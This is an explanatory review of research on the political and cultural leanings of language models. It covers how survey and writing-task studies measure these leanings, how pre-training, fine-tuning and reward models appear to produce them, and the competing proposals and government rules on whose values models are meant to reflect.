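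Even extreme probabilities can result from the order of the options, though. A model that puts 99% on whichever option comes first also averages out to an even split when the options are shuffled. Reversing the scale still changed the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are free of the problem.

Some of the Western lean is hard to explain as the result of a model spreading its answers evenly. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, four models, including GPT-4o, always rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, the highest possible score.

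Qi and colleagues also found a lean towards WEIRD countries, using 47 World Values Survey questions and 64 countries and territories. When they considered all five WEIRD traits together, national income predicted the match best, followed by being Western. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared whole distributions of answers, so if people in rich countries are more divided on these questions, that could explain some of the result.

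### The view that models resemble no human group

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, reject the idea that models' answers favor the views of particular groups. They found that models give strongly biased answers with little variety on any one topic, and that the direction of the bias changes at random from topic to topic. They call this "machine bias". If they are right, which group a model's answers match most closely depends largely on which topics the survey happens to cover.

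Human populations are also inconsistent between topics. A country can resemble one neighbour in its attitudes to authority and another in its views on gender roles. Khan and colleagues grouped countries into clusters using Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and found that one or two dimensions were a poor guide to the clusters based on all six, both in the models' answers and in the human data.

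Random errors should also largely cancel out over many topics. If a model's answers still favour one side when averaged over a broad set of issues, chance is a poor explanation. The model may still be far from every human group, but less far from some, as Atari and colleagues found with GPT. So "machine bias" is a good reason not to substitute models for survey respondents, but a weaker reason to doubt that a skew exists.

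### What happens when models can answer freely

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had instructed models to pick an option. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT versions in the experiment never picked one. The researchers read 100 replies that didn't choose an option, drawn from all ten models, and found that 63 argued both sides.

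They then looked closely at GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the models that complied most readily. Small wording changes, such as asking the model to "state" its opinion, moved each model by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

Asking for free text changed the answers more. When the researchers asked for a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear side, GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that some multiple-choice answers came from a tendency to agree with any statement. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were towards the right, so both models had looked more left-wing in the multiple-choice format than in free text.

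One defense of the test, made in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), is that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. The paper accepts that this result describes answers in a fixed format rather than open political reasoning. Agreement between questionnaires rules out a quirk of one test, but not a problem they all share, such as requiring the model to choose an answer.

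The lack of a neutral option can produce a preference by itself. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between countries on a four-point scale, it also showed preferences. When they added a midpoint, it answered "No preference" in every comparison.

### Political lean in writing tasks

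*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with writing requests, which many people send to chatbots, whereas most never give one a political quiz. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million messages that people had sent to chatbots, keeping users' spelling mistakes. Combining every template with a neutral, positive and negative version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers used 636,000 of these to test eight models from 2024, and had one of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, classify each response as for, against or neutral on the issue.

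Even with neutral prompts, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. Sometimes this stance was neutral, as with GPT-4o-mini on the ethics of abortion. On 111 of the 212 issues, though, GPT-4o-mini consistently took a side. Few people would object to it taking a side on domestic violence, but it also wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

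For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the positions of Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models were around −0.5.

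The voters are volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics, so the exact distances are not very reliable. The direction of the lean is much more reliable, because each result averages over 1,000 different requests, which also tests the effect of rewording, and there are no lettered options to bias the answer. These results are the best evidence that the lean towards Democrats is not just a product of opinion polls.

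The eight models were also very similar to one another. The main exception was the Chinese model Qwen, which usually wrote positively about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found a broader difference between Western models, which favoured values such as autonomy, and Chinese models, which favoured values such as harmony. Models can therefore share a lean on most issues and still differ by country on others.

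### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models with questions closer to everyday use. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or move abroad as the eldest child, each ending with "What should I do?" Some prompts named one of nine countries, some were in the local language, and some did both. For the United States, it used only the English version with no country named. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

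The benchmark for each dilemma was the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. The advice was more individualist than the benchmark by 0.76 points on average. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. When a user wanted to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark.

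These numbers are less reliable than they appear. The two scoring models' ratings correlated only moderately (0.575). A bigger problem is that a 3 for a piece of advice doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 derived from a survey. The benchmark for arranged marriage, for example, is how acceptable people find divorce. Aligning the scales differently could make the average gap larger or smaller, or even change its sign.

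The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, which had the lowest survey score, and −0.43 for Japan, which had the highest. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of a group-oriented society. But advice that varied too little between countries would also be too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. All three models did adapt somewhat, since their advice became less individualist when a country was named. The audit makes it plausible that the individualist lean extends to advice, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for the size of that lean.

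### Japan as the default example

A model can also favour some countries simply by mentioning them more often. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that named no place, such as "What values shape family life?", and told the model to choose one. They asked eight models the questions in 24 languages.

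Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the references were to countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and the eighth model mentioned them equally. In English, the eight models together mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 replies. The United States led on geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

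Users rarely ask a chatbot to pick a country, and a preference for Japanese examples doesn't show whether a model's opinions resemble those of Japanese people. The result still matters because it shows a strong skew that the label "Western" doesn't describe. A model might use mostly Japanese examples while giving advice that reflects Californian values, and a survey of values would detect only the skew in the advice.

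### What survives all three checks

The evidence is strongest for the lean towards Democrats' positions on American issues. This lean persists across wordings and appears in ordinary writing tasks, where option order can't be the cause. The international lean towards self-expression and individual choice also persists across wordings, and some of the answers behind it are too one-sided to be an even split. But outside questionnaires, the evidence for it comes mainly from the dilemma audit, whose scale is doubtful.

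More precise claims are much less reliable. Changing the format of the questions can change a model's exact place on the cultural map, the country it is closest to, and small differences between models. The list of groups that base models supposedly represent best may largely reflect how divided opinion is within those groups.

None of these studies ran all three checks on the same models. The newest model in the free-answer tests is a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so anyone making a claim about a later model would need to repeat the checks on it.

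## Tracing the skew to training and choosing what to aim for

A finished model's answers don't show which part of its training produced them. To find out, researchers either compare saved versions of one model (called *checkpoints*) from before and after a training stage, or train their own models on data whose opinions they control. Comparing checkpoints lets researchers study models that people use, but developers change many things between checkpoints. Controlled training can isolate a cause, though usually with small models and artificial data.

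### Before and after post-training

In the OpinionQA study, answers from OpenAI's tuned models had looked more like those of liberal and educated people than its base models' answers did. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries. They tested nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, ranging from base models to finished assistants, on 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in each of seven countries had answered.

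The study measured each model's US lead over other countries, meaning how much closer its answers were to those of the United States than to those of the other country. When Llama 2 was post-trained into Llama 2 Chat, the US lead rose from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points over Jordan, from 1.4 to 3.1 over China, and from −2.5 to 3.5 over Nigeria. The other models showed similar trends. The US lead over Brazil, Germany and Australia did not change significantly, so post-training did not shift the models' answers toward the United States in particular.

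The base models' resemblance to Nigerians may be misleading, because their evenly split answers would look similar if Nigerians were more divided on these questions. Three of the four assistants also learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, with no human raters, so if raters' opinions caused the shift in those three, it was indirectly, through GPT-4's own training.

### Political content in the training data

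Some of the lean could already be in the pre-training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the training data of three open model families and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
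|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

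Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. This correlation doesn't show which dataset mattered, because the four base-training datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match data it never saw almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues claim only an association. Still, the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way on these issues as its later versions, so the lean did not start with post-training.

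### Why supervised fine-tuning has so much influence

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout post-training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and asked each saved checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each free-text reply as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

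The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and 72.3% of its examples on these topics are neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples are supportive. Training on it left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

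Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed much less. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style, and tend to express similar opinions. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is a little too strong because one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points.

A formula set out by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, helps to explain why opinions from fine-tuning tend to last. In the ideal case, preference tuning changes the probability of each answer like this:

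new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. If two answers earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Training on data in which good and bad answers express the same opinion will therefore mostly leave the model's opinions unchanged.

The old probabilities still affect the model's answers when the reward does favour an opinion. For example, a fine-tuned model might support immigration 90% of the time and oppose it 10% of the time. If opposing it earns a higher reward, and β times the difference in reward is 1, the odds of opposing it rise by a factor of about 2.7, but the model still supports immigration 77% of the time.

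To test stronger preference data, Bhatia and colleagues wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO sharply raised the Llama model's support for immigration when the preferred answers supported it, as the fine-tuned model often already did. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, had almost no effect in either direction, probably because it penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model. Google DeepMind's informal research update *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a similar pattern for Gemini's safety behaviour, which seems to come mostly from base training and supervised fine-tuning. But safety behaviour and political opinions may not respond to training in the same way.

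Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked versions of Llama 3.1 70B from successive training stages to answer World Values Survey questions as individual respondents. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of real people's answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.59, and later stages hardly changed it. Accuracy at predicting each person's answer rose by only 0.9 percentage points.

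### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Liu and colleagues controlled the balance of opinion in the data directly. They chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, with the first group's answers making up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each model by counting its matches with each group's majority answers:

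agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that matched its data would score 0.7 after training on a 70% mixture. The actual scores were further from 0.5 than the mixtures were, so the models had amplified the imbalance. Recording only the most likely answer can exaggerate an imbalance, because it turns a 70% preference on every question into 100%, but the amplification remained when the researchers compared the full probabilities.

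These results are for questions that the training data covered in different words. On other questions, the models also moved towards the group that supplied more of the data, but less strongly, and the effect levelled off once that group's share passed about 70%.

When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture. Reasoning therefore reduced the exaggeration, but a model trained mostly on Democrats' answers still gave mostly Democrats' answers.

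The researchers next tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from never agreeing with Democrats to almost always agreeing with them. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning in which Democrats supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers, every version agreed with both parties equally often. A balanced round of DPO left the versions close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed data in which a clear majority of answers came from the other party. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, couldn't restore equality with any mixture of the two parties' answers.

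This makes supervised fine-tuning the most predictable way to correct a skew, but it is also one of the methods that most amplify imbalances in the data. A developer who gets the balance slightly wrong could end up with a model that is more skewed than the data.

Opinions can spread from one model to another through training data that express no opinions. Liu and colleagues had skewed models answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the skew. Developers often train models on other models' output, so this might help explain why assistants from different companies lean the same way. However, the experiment used small models with deliberately strong skews.

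### Whether raters make models liberal

The evidence is mixed on whether the liberal lean comes from young, educated raters, like those who worked on InstructGPT, passing on their own views. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that raters' age, politics and education all influenced what they considered fair. But Durmus and colleagues found no strong effect from the amount of RLHF, and most of the assistants Ryan and colleagues studied shifted without any direct human feedback.

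Reward models are useful for studying raters' influence because they learn directly from preference judgements. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 OpinionQA questions, then turned the scores into opinion distributions. These best matched the opinions of people from the American South who had less formal education, which is roughly the opposite of what the simple explanation predicts.

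The finding on education is among the less certain ones because the seven models agreed less on how to rank education groups (an average correlation of 0.42) than income groups (0.91). Like base models, they also matched people with incomes under $30,000 well and people with strong political views poorly, so some of these matches may again reflect only how divided a group is. Elle's result is a reason to doubt the simple explanation, but it is weak evidence that reward models favour Southerners' opinions.

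In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that open reward models leaned left politically, and larger ones more so. Reward models that they trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness also tended to lean left. Raters' political preferences probably don't explain the second result, although the people who compiled the datasets still chose which truths to include.

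Part of what a reward model favours comes from the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers then trained their own pairs and found that the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference judgements. Favouring "Freedom" over "Love" is not a political or national skew, but if other values carry over in the same way, replacing the raters would only partly change what a reward model favours.

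A reward model's opinions may also not carry over to the assistant it helps train. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind an assistant called Starling to score countries on 554 questions, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking correlated at 0.85 with Americans' favourability ratings in a 2023 Gallup poll. But the assistant's ranking stayed close to its base model's, perhaps because the assistant's training had included few such questions.

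To measure raters' influence properly, researchers need to know who the raters are, but most developers of human preference data since InstructGPT have not reported this. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their age, education, religion and other traits. Many of the participants' conversations with language models were about values or controversial subjects, and Bhatia and colleagues drew test questions from these conversations. A developer who knows which raters disagreed must still decide whose judgement should count.

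### Whose values to aim for

One option is to match the opinions of the population a model serves. Liu and colleagues aim for equal agreement with both groups because favouring one may leave the other's opinions poorly represented. But matching a population's opinions would also copy its prejudices. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife.

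A model trained to match people's answers can also fail to reproduce how much those answers vary. Ziaei fine-tuned a model on survey answers and made it the most accurate of the 16 tested at predicting individuals' responses. But the answers it simulated for Nigerians had only 11% of the spread found among real Nigerians, compared with 70% to 87% for WEIRD countries.

Others would have the model offer several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers. This respects disagreement and leaves the choice to the user. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and that decision can be as partisan as choosing a single answer.

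The public could make such decisions by writing the model's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting "constitution". The democratic argument for this is that people who must live with a model's values should have a say in them. However, a vote among Americans gives Nigerians no say, and a majority can adopt rules that harm a minority. New principles also may not remove a skew. On OpinionQA, the model trained on the public's constitution had political leanings similar to those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

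Requiring models to respect human rights would rule out some answers regardless of what the local majority thinks. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, warn that making models less WEIRD could also make them repeat discriminatory beliefs. They gave five models World Values Survey questions and had three models vote on whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had the highest violation rate (15.6%), and GPT-4 had the lowest (11.9%).

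The other results give the warning less support. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, and Qwen, one of the least, scored almost the same, at 13.9% and 14.0%. GPT-3.5 did worst, at 16.7%, when judged by the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A floor also leaves most political disputes open, and people disagree about where it lies. The two researchers who checked the votes, for example, disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights.

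President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Supporters argue that agencies serve citizens of every party and should not pay for tools that take sides. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order does not regulate models sold to anyone else.

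Training can make a model take sides less often, as training on WildChat did. But Ceron and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance would mean giving one to defences of Nazism. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and many Americans would dispute that the order's example of a dogma is one. The order also forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements, but much of the skew researchers have traced appears to be unintentional.

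Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, and require developers to prevent discrimination. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 adds detailed security requirements for training data and models' answers. The government argues that the state is responsible for social stability and should therefore set limits on a technology that influences so many people. The main objection is that citizens may not share the state's values, and they have few safe ways to say so when the government also controls the press.
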